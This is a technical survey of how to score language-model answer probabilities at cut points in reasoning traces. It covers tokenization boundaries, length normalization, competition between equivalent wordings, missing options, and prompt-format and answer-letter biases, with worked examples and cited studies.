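Ending a prompt with a space can make the expected next word very improbable. In an example from Vieira and colleagues, GPT-2 gives " one" a probability of 0.98 after "In the kingdom of the blind, the". If the prompt ends with a space, "one" gets a probability of 0.0000005, even though the intended text is the same. This happens because the space before a word in the training data is nearly always part of that word's token, so ordinary words hardly ever follow a separate space token. Vieira and colleagues call this the prompt boundary problem.

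Rescaling can hide such a collapse. If the probabilities of all the answer letters shrink by the same factor, their rescaled values stay the same, and only the option mass shows the drop. The top letter can change only if some letters' probabilities shrink by a larger factor than others.

Other characters can have the same effect. If the vocabulary has a token for an opening brace followed by a backslash, ending the prefix with the brace artificially lowers the probability of LaTeX fractions, which start with a backslash, but doesn't affect whole numbers. To check for this, the experimenter can tokenize the prefix by itself and again with each candidate answer attached. If attaching an answer changes the prefix's tokens, the boundary between prefix and answer falls inside a token.

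The simplest fix is to move the boundary, for instance by deleting the final space. Another is token healing, which removes the last token of the prompt and has the model choose a new one that starts with the same characters. This works for the proverb but fails on "Hello, worl", which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Token healing removes only the "l", so " wor" stays in the prompt and the model can't choose the single token " world".

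Vieira and colleagues solve the problem exactly by adding up the probabilities of all token sequences whose text begins with the prompt, including those whose last token runs past the end of the prompt. For "Hello, worl" there are 36,608 such sequences, but the one that ends in " world" has 98% of the probability. Their practical algorithm therefore keeps only the most probable groups of sequences. They tested it on Wikipedia text with four models, one of them a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The error, measured against a reference that kept 128 groups, leveled off once the algorithm kept about eight groups.

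The prefix is the same at every cut point, so a boundary error may well shift the log-odds by a roughly constant amount. This isn't guaranteed, because a model that has already worked out its answer may depend less on the exact boundary, as the test with step-by-step reasoning suggests.

An answer's score should include the probability that the answer ends there. Suppose a model gives "12" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "0" a probability of 0.9, so that after writing "12" it will most likely continue to 120. A readout that scores only "12" gives the answer 12 a probability of 0.5, although its actual probability is at most 0.05.

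Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, found this error in many studies of how people read. Tokenizers like GPT-2's mark where a word begins but not where it ends, so the probability of the token " mark" also covers "marker" and "marking". With *c* as the context, their correction is

P(word | *c*) = P(tokens of the word | *c*) × P(a new word begins | *c*, word) / P(a new word begins | *c*)

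where the end of the text counts as a new word. At any one cut point, the denominator is the same for all candidates and cancels when the experimenter rescales. The middle term doesn't cancel. It is high for a complete answer and low for one that the model is likely to continue.

Pimentel and Meister repeated earlier analyses of reading times and word lengths with the correction. The results changed little, and the conclusions stayed the same. When the results were pooled over all models, though, the correction improved predictions of reading times by a statistically significant amount in each of four datasets.

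Numbers are more prone to this error than ordinary words, because one candidate is often the beginning of another. The error can also change the shape of a curve, because a model may split its probability between 12 and 120 early in the trace and put nearly all of it on 120 later. Restricting the problems to those with single-token answers, as Datta and colleagues did, doesn't fully prevent this, because the model's wrong answer may be longer than one token. Even a letter can be ambiguous, since the token " A" after "Answer:" could be the start of "A train". The remedy is to score the answer together with whatever closes it, such as the closing brace of a LaTeX box or the final quotation mark in a JSON record.

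### How much the other tokenizations add

Even with the right boundaries, scoring a single tokenization leaves out the probability of unusual ways of splitting the same answer. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, trained models on English and German news and used 128 tokenizations of each test document to estimate its total probability across all tokenizations. Including the other tokenizations lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by only about 0.3% on English news, from 22.62 to 22.56. The reduction was 1.9% on abstracts of scientific papers, which were less like the training data.

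Chirkova and colleagues developed an estimate that works with any tokenizer and applied it to GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model. With 30 samples per text, the log-probability usually improved by less than 0.5%. The largest improvement was 2.0%, for GPT-2 on transcripts of White House speeches. For 90% of words in Wikipedia articles, the canonical tokenization had more than 99.9% of the estimated probability. It had less than half for only 0.7% of words, mostly rare, complex ones such as "temnospondyls".

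In absolute terms, GPT-2's gap was 0.0204 bits per character on the speeches and 0.0028 on news. At those rates, the full probability of a ten-character answer would be about 15% higher than the probability of its canonical tokenization on the speeches and 2% higher on news. An error of this size will seldom change the ranking of answers that are common words or numbers. It could matter for technical terms, or for languages such as Basque and Urdu, where Chirkova and colleagues found gaps of 1% or more in the log-probability.

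Nobody can compute the full sum over tokenizations efficiently for long texts, but answers are short. Cao and Rimell found that about five tokenizations supplied most of the sum even for whole documents. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) reports that a large part of the probability outside the canonical sequence lies in almost canonical ones. Scoring the canonical sequence and a few close variants should therefore be enough for most readouts.

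Another result from Cao and Rimell may matter more along a trace. They measured the loss (negative log-probability) on words that occurred several times in a document. On the English news test set, words of more than one token had an average loss of 12.2 at their first appearance. The loss fell to 4.1 when such a word was repeated with the same tokens, but rose to 20.4 when it was repeated with different tokens. *Broken Tokens?* reports that models handle unusual tokenizations well in the text they receive, but the model Cao and Rimell tested rarely switched tokenization when repeating a word.

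The model had seen only canonical tokenizations in training, so these figures probably exaggerate the effect of a missing space. The same mechanism could still change the shape of a readout's curve. Once the trace has mentioned a candidate, the model becomes much more likely to copy its exact tokens. A readout that scores those tokens may therefore jump more at that point than one whose prefix requires different tokens. Comparing the two readouts would show how much of the jump comes from copying.

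### Four ways to score a longer answer

Suppose the candidates are "2.5", whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and "zero", a single token with a probability of 0.42. The scoring rule determines which answer ranks higher.

| Score | "2.5" | "zero" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the token probabilities | 0.405 | 0.42 | "zero" |
| Log-probability per token | −0.30 | −0.87 | "2.5" |
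| Log-probability per byte | −0.30 | −0.22 | "zero" |
| Arithmetic mean of the token probabilities | 0.77 | 0.42 | "2.5" |

The log-probability per token corresponds to the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.74 for "2.5" and 0.42 for "zero". Dividing the log-probability by the number of bytes instead reverses the ranking, because "2.5" has three bytes and "zero" has four.

Only the product of the token probabilities gives the probability that the model writes this string next. Rescaling the geometric means would give "2.5" a probability of 0.64, even though a model sampling its answers would write "zero" slightly more often. The product is therefore the right score for the stop-now answer, provided that it includes the closing token. Length normalization is for testing whether a model can pick out the right answer regardless of how many tokens that answer takes.

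Like the arithmetic mean that DEER uses, the geometric mean can be high even when one token has a low probability, because predictable tokens raise the average. If an answer has one token with probability 0.3 and four formatting tokens with probabilities close to 1, the product is about 0.3, but the geometric mean is about 0.79.

If the candidate is the same string at every cut point in a trace, dividing by length shrinks its log-probability curve by a constant factor. The rises and falls stay where they were but look smaller. For example, if the probability of a three-token answer rises 125-fold, from 0.001 to 0.125, its geometric mean rises only fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5. The curves for candidates of different lengths shrink by different factors, however, so the point at which one overtakes another can move.

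The arithmetic mean of the token probabilities can rise when the probability of the whole answer falls. If the probabilities of an answer's two tokens go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.1 and 1.0, the probability of the answer falls from 0.25 to 0.10, but the mean rises from 0.50 to 0.55. In DEER, the model also writes a new trial answer each time, so the average can rise simply because a fraction with a lot of predictable LaTeX has replaced a one-digit answer.

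### What evaluation standards chose

Benchmark designers met the length problem before anyone plotted readouts along long traces. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a note from the research group behind a widely used evaluation tool, compares the product, the per-token score, the per-byte score and a score that subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question:

log P(*a* | question) − log P(*a*)

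The tool reports accuracy with the product and with the per-byte score. It omits the per-token score because that depends on the tokenizer. Two models could give every text the same probability and still get different per-token scores if their tokenizers split the text differently. Using per-token scores to compare readout curves between models has the same problem.

Subtracting the unconditional log-probability corrects for answers that are unlikely in any context, but it takes an extra run of the model. If the candidate answers are fixed, the subtracted term for each one is the same at every cut point, so the subtraction shifts each candidate's log-probability curve by a constant. This can change the cut point at which one candidate overtakes another, but not the shape of either curve.

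Gu and colleagues compared these scores on ten benchmarks, measuring answer length in characters instead of bytes. They tested 15 openly available base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them further trained to follow instructions. *OLMES* prescribes the unconditional correction for three benchmarks whose answers tend to contain unexpected phrases, such as "Whirlpool bath" instead of the more usual "Bathtub". It prescribes the per-character score for five others. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, that score was best for all 15 models. On MMLU, the unconditional correction was best for eight models and the per-character score for seven, and Gu and colleagues chose the per-character score because it takes less computation.

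The remaining two benchmarks get no correction. The answers in one of them are "yes" and "no", and dividing by characters would give "yes" an accidental advantage because it has an extra letter. On every benchmark, the prescribed score came within about one percentage point of the best choice for each model. But Gu and colleagues judged the scores mainly by accuracy, which doesn't show that the winning score matches what a model would write.

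*OLMES* also tests each model with answer letters, which need no length correction, and keeps the better result. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with answer strings. The eight weakest models did little better than chance with letters there. One 7-billion-parameter model began to handle the letter format only after training on about 400 billion tokens. Letters are therefore the easiest way to avoid length effects when a capable reasoning model answers a question with listed options.

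### Recent tests of length corrections

Dividing by length can replace one bias with another. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B sort texts into ten topics. When each label was scored by the product of its token probabilities, the model chose the one-token labels "Health" and "Sports" far too often. When they used the geometric mean instead, which adjusts for length, it chose "Business & Finance" too often, because "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &" and raises the average.

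Their own method divides the geometric mean by a baseline, which they measure by giving the model inputs without content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. They tested it on eight classification datasets with five examples in the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 54.2 with the product, 54.7 with the geometric mean and 63.5 with their method. Their method did worse than the product on two datasets with a few simple labels. Dividing the product by a baseline gave only 15.4, because it strongly favored long labels. *OLMES* prescribes a very similar correction, the unconditional one, for three benchmarks, so its success there doesn't carry over to every set of candidates.

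Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, also finds that dividing by length often overcorrects and favors long answers. The paper proposes "Bayesian accuracy", which computes each candidate's probability under an explicit assumption about how likely answers of each length are. This method needs no extra runs of the model and showed less length bias than either the product or the length-normalized score. If that assumption were fixed along a trace, a correction based only on length would shift the log-odds between two fixed answers by a constant.

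Results for models that take images as well as text are less encouraging. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), both length normalization and the unconditional correction helped when the correct option was shorter than the others and hurt when it was longer. The average gains were small or negative. This pattern is surprising because dividing by length normally favors longer answers. Anyone using a correction should therefore probably test it separately on questions with short and long correct answers.

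Answer length can also distort the evaluation of a readout. If the grading method favors answers of a certain length, a confidence score that depends on length will look better than it is. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites earlier work in which a score based on the probability of the whole response had a rank correlation with length whose magnitude was 0.9. The paper avoids this bias by grading numbers and option letters by exact match. However, an answer that the grader can't match to any option still counts as wrong, so if this happens more often with long responses, the grading will again be biased by length.

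## Scoring experiments on equivalent wordings and missing options

Even with the right tokenization and length correction, a readout can miss most of an answer's probability, because the model may give more probability to another wording. For example, "PC" and "computer" mean the same thing, but if the candidate set contains only "computer", the readout leaves out any probability the model gives to "PC".

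### One answer, several wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to one, so strings that mean the same thing take probability from each other. In a toy example from *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025), the question is "Who barks?" and the options are "dog" and "cat". The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4, so "cat" wins even though the model would name some kind of dog 60% of the time.

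Holtzman and colleagues report the same effect in a real model, GPT-3. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, it ranks "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A." Plain scoring therefore favors answers with few paraphrases.

Their correction, domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, divides each answer's probability by the probability it has without the question:

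score(*a*) = P(*a* | question) / P(*a* | domain prompt)

The domain prompt is a short text that invites the right kind of answer without posing a specific question, such as "? the answer is:". The logarithm of this score is the unconditional correction that *OLMES* prescribes for some benchmarks. One of their example questions is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The probabilities below are invented.

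| Answer | After the question | After the domain prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Puddle" | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 20 |
| "Whirlpool bath" | 0.0004 | 0.000001 | 400 |

"Puddle" is five times as probable as "Whirlpool bath" because "Bathtub" takes most of the latter's probability. But adding the question multiplies the probability of "Whirlpool bath" by 400 and that of "Puddle" by only 20, so "Whirlpool bath" scores highest after the correction.

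Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, using 16 test sets and no examples in the prompt. The correction was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the test sets, depending on the model. For the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, where many answers are stock phrases.

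To test whether competition was the cause, they reversed the problems in COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. Normally the model scores two possible causes after "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, it scores the same sentence, "the bar closed", after each cause. In one example, changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" lowered the original log-probability from about −16 to about −20, but the reversed one stayed at about −12.

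They conclude that competition was the main reason for the poor results of plain scoring, but their accuracy figures support this only weakly. Averaged over the eight models, plain scoring reached 71.9% on the original problems and 72.7% on the reversed ones, while the correction reached 74.8% on the originals. Removing the competition therefore raised accuracy by less than one point, compared with about three for the correction. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have lowered accuracy somewhat, but the correction may also help for reasons mostly unrelated to synonyms.

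The corrected score also does not estimate the answer the model would give if it stopped now. It can exceed one, and it measures how much the question raises an answer's probability rather than how often the model would write that answer. The divisor stays the same at every cut point in a trace, but the competition between wordings may change. Once the trace has settled on the phrase "whirlpool bath", the model will probably copy it, and "bathtub" will take little probability away. A divisor that was about right at the start would then score the bath too high.

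### When competition can change the top answer

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, looked for a way to measure the competition itself. They define it as the probability that the readout misses, added up over the options:

competition = Σₐ [P(all wordings of *a*) − P(*a*)]

Nobody can list every wording of an answer. But all the missing wordings lie outside the candidate set, so the competition can't be larger than 1 minus the option mass. It follows that competition cannot change the top answer when

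1 − option mass < P(top option) − P(second option)

Suppose the top two options have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, the remaining options share 0.05, and 0.15 lies outside the list. Even if the whole 0.15 belonged to other wordings of the second option, that option would reach only 0.45, so the top answer would not change. If the top two options instead had 0.45 and 0.30, with 0.25 outside the list, the second option could reach 0.55 and overtake the first. The top answer could still be right, since the 0.25 may have nothing to do with the second option.

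The condition guarantees the ranking but not the exact probabilities. In the safe example, the top option's full probability could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.65, depending on how much of the outside probability belongs to it. The condition also requires that no option be the start of another, as "12" is of "120". Wiegreffe and colleagues found at most 24 such cases among 1,140 MMLU questions.

They applied the condition to six models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's text-davinci-003. When the prompt contained only the question, that model met the condition on at most 11% of the MMLU questions. When the prompt listed the options with letters and the readout scored the letters, it met the condition on at least 99.8%, so synonyms are not the problem for most current readouts on multiple-choice questions.

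### More option mass without more accuracy

Raising the option mass raised accuracy for only some models, which is not what we would expect if competition were holding accuracy down. These results are for MMLU with one example in the prompt, where guessing would give 25%. The first number in each cell is for the question alone, and the second is for lettered options.

| Model | Option mass | Accuracy |
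|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | 2.6% → 98.5% | 34.2% → 26.4% |
| OPT 30B | 2.5% → 97.9% | 33.9% → 27.3% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 4.4% → 98.7% | 38.5% → 41.2% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 3.4% → 99.4% | 34.2% → 54.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.9% → 99.9% | 47.5% → 65.3% |

Curie and OPT learned to answer with a letter but chose the letter almost at random, and another comparison helps explain why. Without any examples, showing the models the options but not the question raised the average option mass on MMLU from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised it by 3 more points but raised accuracy by about 12. Option mass mostly reflects whether the model has understood the form of the answer, so a high value is little evidence that it has solved the problem.

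In the same experiments, Holtzman and colleagues' correction raised text-davinci-003's accuracy from 47.5% to 51.9% when the prompt contained only the question, but lowered it from 65.3% to 52.9% when the prompt also listed lettered options. Wiegreffe and colleagues advise against such corrections when the prompt shows the options and the model has been trained to follow instructions. That advice should also apply to reasoning models, which have had this kind of training.

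### What rescaling hides along a trace

Option mass matters more for a trace than for a benchmark, because it can change between cut points. Suppose a question has two options.

| Cut point | A | B | Option mass | A after rescaling | Possible full probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 to 0.96 |
| Late | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 to 0.62 |

A plot of the rescaled values would be flat at 60%, as if the model's view had never changed. The late reading is fairly precise, and A's lead is safe under Wiegreffe and colleagues' condition because the probability outside the listed options is 0.05, less than A's lead of 0.19. The early reading is close to meaningless because 0.90 of the probability is outside the options and A leads by only 0.02.

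Work on reasoning traces commonly rescales probabilities over the answer options. *STEP* (2026) appends "Final Answer:" after each reasoning step and applies the softmax to the candidates alone. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts each trace at every tenth of its length and also rescales over the options. A simple alternative is to keep both the correct answer's own probability and its probability relative to the other options, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) does in a study of benchmarks for base models.

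Commercial interfaces make the problem worse when they return only the 20 most probable tokens. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which has models imitate survey respondents, estimates how likely the missing options are from the probability left over after those 20 tokens. If none of the options is among the 20, it records equal probabilities for all of them. On a curve, these would look like indecision between the options, even though the model was about to write something else.

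Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, gave three Qwen3 models a prompt that quoted a reading question, including its instruction to answer with a letter from A to D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The allowed replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The option mass, or total probability of these five numbers, had a median below 0.00000002, because the models were about to answer the quoted question first. When the researchers started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the median rose above 0.999.

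After rescaling, both readings looked like ordinary forecasts. To compare them, the researchers computed the AUC, the chance that a reader who succeeded had received a higher forecast than one who failed. The AUC averaged 0.49 without the added words, no better than chance, and 0.62 with them. The forecasts made with the added words still had a slightly larger squared error than a constant forecast of 50%, so a high option mass doesn't guarantee good probabilities.

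A low option mass doesn't always ruin the ranking. Guo and colleagues also examined a confidence score that asks a model whether its own answer is true. On MMLU, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, yet their rescaled values separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.66. Taking the readout where the listed replies had nearly all the probability gave an AUC of 0.63. A low option mass is therefore a reason to check the readout against its target before rejecting it.

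These readings all come from the start of a reply, with reasoning turned off. As at an early cut point, the model may be about to write something other than an answer. In an extreme case from Ansari (2026), *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Qwen3-0.6B was asked for a random integer in its default mode. It gave a probability of 0.99965 to the marker that opens its reasoning and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ to all the valid integers combined. Option mass is probably high at the end of a trace. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that after completed reasoning on AQuA, the five most probable tokens were the five option letters.

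Option mass can also predict how often sampled replies will be valid. In one of Ansari's tests, with reasoning off, the computed mass on valid integers was 0.150, and 14.4% of 5,000 sampled replies were valid. Ansari's main analysis leaves out every distribution with a mass below 0.10, and Guo and colleagues treat a median mass below 0.5 as a warning. Both thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but readers can apply a different one only if the researchers publish the mass at each cut point.

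The probability mass on the listed answers doesn't show where the rest went. It may be on a synonym, an introductory phrase, further reasoning or an answer that isn't on the list. Guo and colleagues recommend looking at the most probable token overall and letting the model continue for a few words, which usually shows which of these it is.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Another remedy is to collect the different wordings and add up their probabilities. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues later refined. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a typical version. The researchers sample *k* answers and give each pair to a second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another. If each answer follows from the other, the two go into the same group. A group's share *p* is its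 number of answers divided by *k*, and the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose ten sampled answers to the question about North America consist of three "USA", three "United States" and four "Canada". Counted as strings, "Canada" leads with 40%, and the entropy is 1.09. Counted by meaning, the United States leads with 60%, and the entropy falls to 0.67.

The shares are more useful as a readout than the entropy, which is zero for a model that always gives the same wrong answer. The experimenter can compute the shares from forced answers or from free continuations. Continuations should be grouped by comparing only their final answers, as *Adaptive Termination for Multi-round Parallel Reasoning* (2025) does.

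Comparing answers in pairs takes a lot of computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each pair must be checked in both directions, so a trace with ten answers at each of 31 cut points would need 310 answers and 2,790 checks. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) avoids the pairwise checks by converting each answer and its question into a single vector and grouping vectors that lie close together. Small samples also miss rare answers. An answer with a probability of 5% will be absent from ten samples about 60% of the time.

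A variant in *Semantic Energy* (2025) weights each sampled answer by its chain-rule probability instead of counting it once. This makes better use of a few samples, but it rescales the sampled answers' probabilities to sum to 1, so it hides the probability of answers that weren't sampled, just as a fixed list hides the probability of answers not on the list.

It is harder to decide which answers count as the same. A strict check, which requires each answer to imply the other, would separate "dog" from "puppy" because a dog need not be a puppy, even though both answer "Who barks?" equally well. The same goes for "whirlpool bath" and "bathtub". *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, uses a language model to group the answers and acknowledges that several groupings can be valid. Its instructions are to group answers that recommend the same class of drug and to separate answers that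 recommend different drugs, but two drugs of one class fit both rules. A looser rule makes the model being tested look more certain, so the choice of rule affects the certainty that researchers are trying to measure.

Mathematics is easier, because a parser like the one that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use can do the grouping.

When two answers on the list are equivalent, the experimenter should add their probabilities, because models may not split probability evenly between them. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three decision models, which return probabilities for a list of choices instead of writing text. Given five identical copies of a correct choice, the models should have assigned 0.20 to each. The average gap between the most and least probable copies was 17 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset.

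### Questions without a list of options

For an open-ended question, the experimenter has to get the candidate answers from the model. *Thought Anchors* (2025) does this by adding "Therefore, the final answer is" and the start of a LaTeX box after every sentence of a trace, then sampling 100 answers. A trace of 200 sentences therefore needs 20,000 short answers. The paper then compares the answer distributions before and after each sentence.

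Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, use a method that takes less compute. They asked a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model open-ended questions about future events, closed the reasoning section while it was still empty, and searched for the eight most probable answers. They then rescaled the eight probabilities to sum to one. The result had a correlation of 0.982 with the distribution of sampled forced answers and included plausible answers that 50 samples had missed.

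Some of the eight strings may be the same answer worded differently, though. The paper lists "the FBI", "F.B.I." and "the Federal Bureau of Investigations" as valid ways of writing one name, and an entropy computed over strings would count them as different answers. Using only eight strings also caps the entropy at ln 8, or 2.08, which is its value when all eight are equally probable. The reported values run from 0 to 2.1, so for questions at the top of that range, the model's real uncertainty was probably greater than the measured entropy.

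Forced answers were still more accurate when the entropy was lower. They were right about 56% of the time in the third of questions with the lowest entropy, compared with 13% in the third with the highest. When the forced answer was wrong, the correct one was usually missing from the candidates, so the rescaled probabilities covered only wrong answers.

Some readouts need no candidate answers. *EAT* uses next-token entropy and also tests a stopping rule that counts the different answers among several samples. Neither gives the probability of a particular answer.

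### When the favored answer is missing

A model may also favor an answer that the experimenter's list leaves out. Suppose a trace has reached 46, and the options are 37, 48, 52 and 60. If the readout scores the numbers themselves, 46 takes most of the probability, and the low option mass alerts the experimenter to the problem. If it scores letters, the option mass may still be high, because a model that has learned to reply with a letter can put nearly all its probability on the four letters even though none of them stands for 46.

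Recent tests suggest that models often choose a wrong option when the correct one is missing. When Munot gave the three decision models lists with no correct option, two of them answered every time, with an average top probability of 0.49 to 0.87. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) removed the correct option from questions about videos, and six models' confidence in their chosen options hardly changed.

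Adding "None of the above" to the list doesn't reliably fix the problem of a missing option. The video models gave it very little probability. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B was right only 3.2% of the time on questions where "None of the above" was correct, and mostly picked well-known names instead. None of these three studies measured probabilities along a reasoning trace, and a reasoning model that has just written "46" might well do better.

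Rescaling can work somewhat better for the reverse task, predicting what a model will choose once an option is removed. It assumes that removing an option leaves the ratios between the other options' probabilities unchanged. Munot took lists with several correct choices, removed the most probable correct one, and compared the rescaled probability of the next most probable correct choice with the probability the model gave it after the removal. The two differed by 0.01 to 0.13 on average.

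A better way to check for a missing answer is to take a second reading at the same cut point, with a prefix that lets the model write its answer freely. If it writes 46 while the letter for 48 has a rescaled probability of 0.80, the letter readout may still be a correct stop-now answer for a system that accepts only letters, but reporting it as 80% confidence that the answer is 48 would be a mistake.

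## Scoring experiments on prompt format, option order and answer letters

A readout can change when the experimenter reorders the options, relabels them or alters the prompt's layout, even if it covers every wording of every answer. Because the question stays the same, the size of the change shows how much the readout depends on the way the experimenter asks it.

### Measuring bias with an empty question

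In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that people usually prompted with a few solved examples followed by a new question. One task was to label film reviews as positive or negative. With four examples in the prompt, changing only their order raised the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%.

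The researchers traced this to GPT-3's bias toward labels that were frequent in the examples, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. After three positive examples and then a negative one, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. On a set of articles split equally among topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

To measure the combined bias, they replaced the review with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would split its probability evenly, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Their correction, called contextual calibration, multiplies the vector of answer probabilities *p* by a matrix:

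scores = *W* *p*, with *W* = diag(*p*_cf)⁻¹

Here *p*_cf contains the probabilities after the content-free input. The formula divides each answer's probability by its content-free probability, so "Positive" is chosen only if its original probability is above 0.618, rather than 0.5. Calibration usually means making confidence match accuracy, which this method isn't designed to do despite its name.

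With four examples, the correction raised the small model's accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The 175-billion-parameter model gained less than a point on the reviews, but its accuracy at sorting news articles by topic rose from 61.0% to 85.9%.

Zhao and colleagues needed only the top answer. Their general formula also applies a softmax to the scores, which doesn't affect the ranking but distorts the probabilities. In the example, it would turn a probability of 1 for "Positive" into 0.83. For a readout, it is better to divide by the content-free probabilities and rescale the results to sum to one.

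The content-free input can also introduce a bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", the model leans towards yes because the two texts match. This kind of correction is harder to apply to a reasoning trace, since a half-finished argument has no obvious content-free version. An experimenter could measure the bias with an empty trace, but the correction would be right at later cut points only if the bias stayed the same.

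### Punctuation, spacing and capitals

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts: separators, spacing, capitalization and the style of list labels. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks and, in most of their tests, took the valid answer with the highest probability, as a readout does. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Accuracy still depended on format in larger models and when prompts included more examples.

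No format was best for every model. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least two points in another.

These models are old, and their prompts contained solved examples, which prompts for readouts on reasoning traces usually lack. But *Mind the Gap* found differences of up to 11.7 points from a single space in newer models. Accuracy may also understate the effect of format on individual readings, because two formats can be equally accurate overall while giving different probabilities on many questions.

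### A preference for certain letters

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. For the open models, they compared the probabilities of the answer letters. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the options in their original order, 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to A, and 41.2% when they moved them all to D. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest with the correct answers at C (74.2%) and lowest with them at D (60.9%).

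A model might prefer the letter A itself or whichever option comes first. To separate the two preferences, the researchers shuffled the labels, so that B could appear beside any option in the list. They measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters of the correct answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, shuffling the labels only reduced the bias from 5.5 points to 5.1, but removing them and having the model write out its chosen option reduced it to 1.0. The letters were therefore the main cause of this model's bias, although some other models, including LLaMA-30B, still clearly preferred certain positions.

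Removing the letters from a readout would require the experimenter to score whole answer strings, which brings back the problem that a string's probability depends on its length and wording.

Zheng and colleagues instead try to divide the bias out. They assume that the probability of a letter is proportional to a product:

P(letter) ∝ (preference for the letter) × (preference for the option beside it)

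They also assume that neither preference depends on the order of the options. If so, reading the same question in several orders can separate the two preferences.

### Averaging over option orders

Suppose a model is asked whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. The experimenter reads the probability of each answer letter with the options in both orders. The readings here are invented.

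| Reading | A | B | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is A, Sydney is B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Sydney is A, Canberra is B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average of the probabilities | | | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Average of the log-odds | | | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The model picks A both times, so its answer changes with the order. The odds of Canberra against Sydney are 9 to 1 in the first reading and 0.25 to 1 in the second. Let *r* be the odds without any letter bias, and let *b* be the factor by which the model favors A. Then

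*r* × *b* = 9 and *r* / *b* = 0.25

Multiplying the two equations gives *r*² = 2.25, so *r* = 1.5. Dividing them gives *b*² = 36, so *b* = 6. Without the letter bias, the odds of Canberra over Sydney are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.60. The bias toward A over B is 6 to 1. Averaging the log-odds of the two readings gives the same result, because the bias cancels when it is added in one reading and subtracted in the other.

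Averaging the probabilities gives 0.55 because a strong letter bias pulls the average towards an even split. Zheng and colleagues used this kind of average as a baseline and noticed that it flattened the distributions.

The right number depends on the purpose. If reasoning is stopped now, a system that always lists Canberra first and samples its answers will choose Canberra 90% of the time, while one that shuffles the options will choose it 55% of the time. The 0.60 estimates how strongly the model would prefer Canberra without the letter bias, so it doesn't predict how often either system will choose it. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two preferences multiply.

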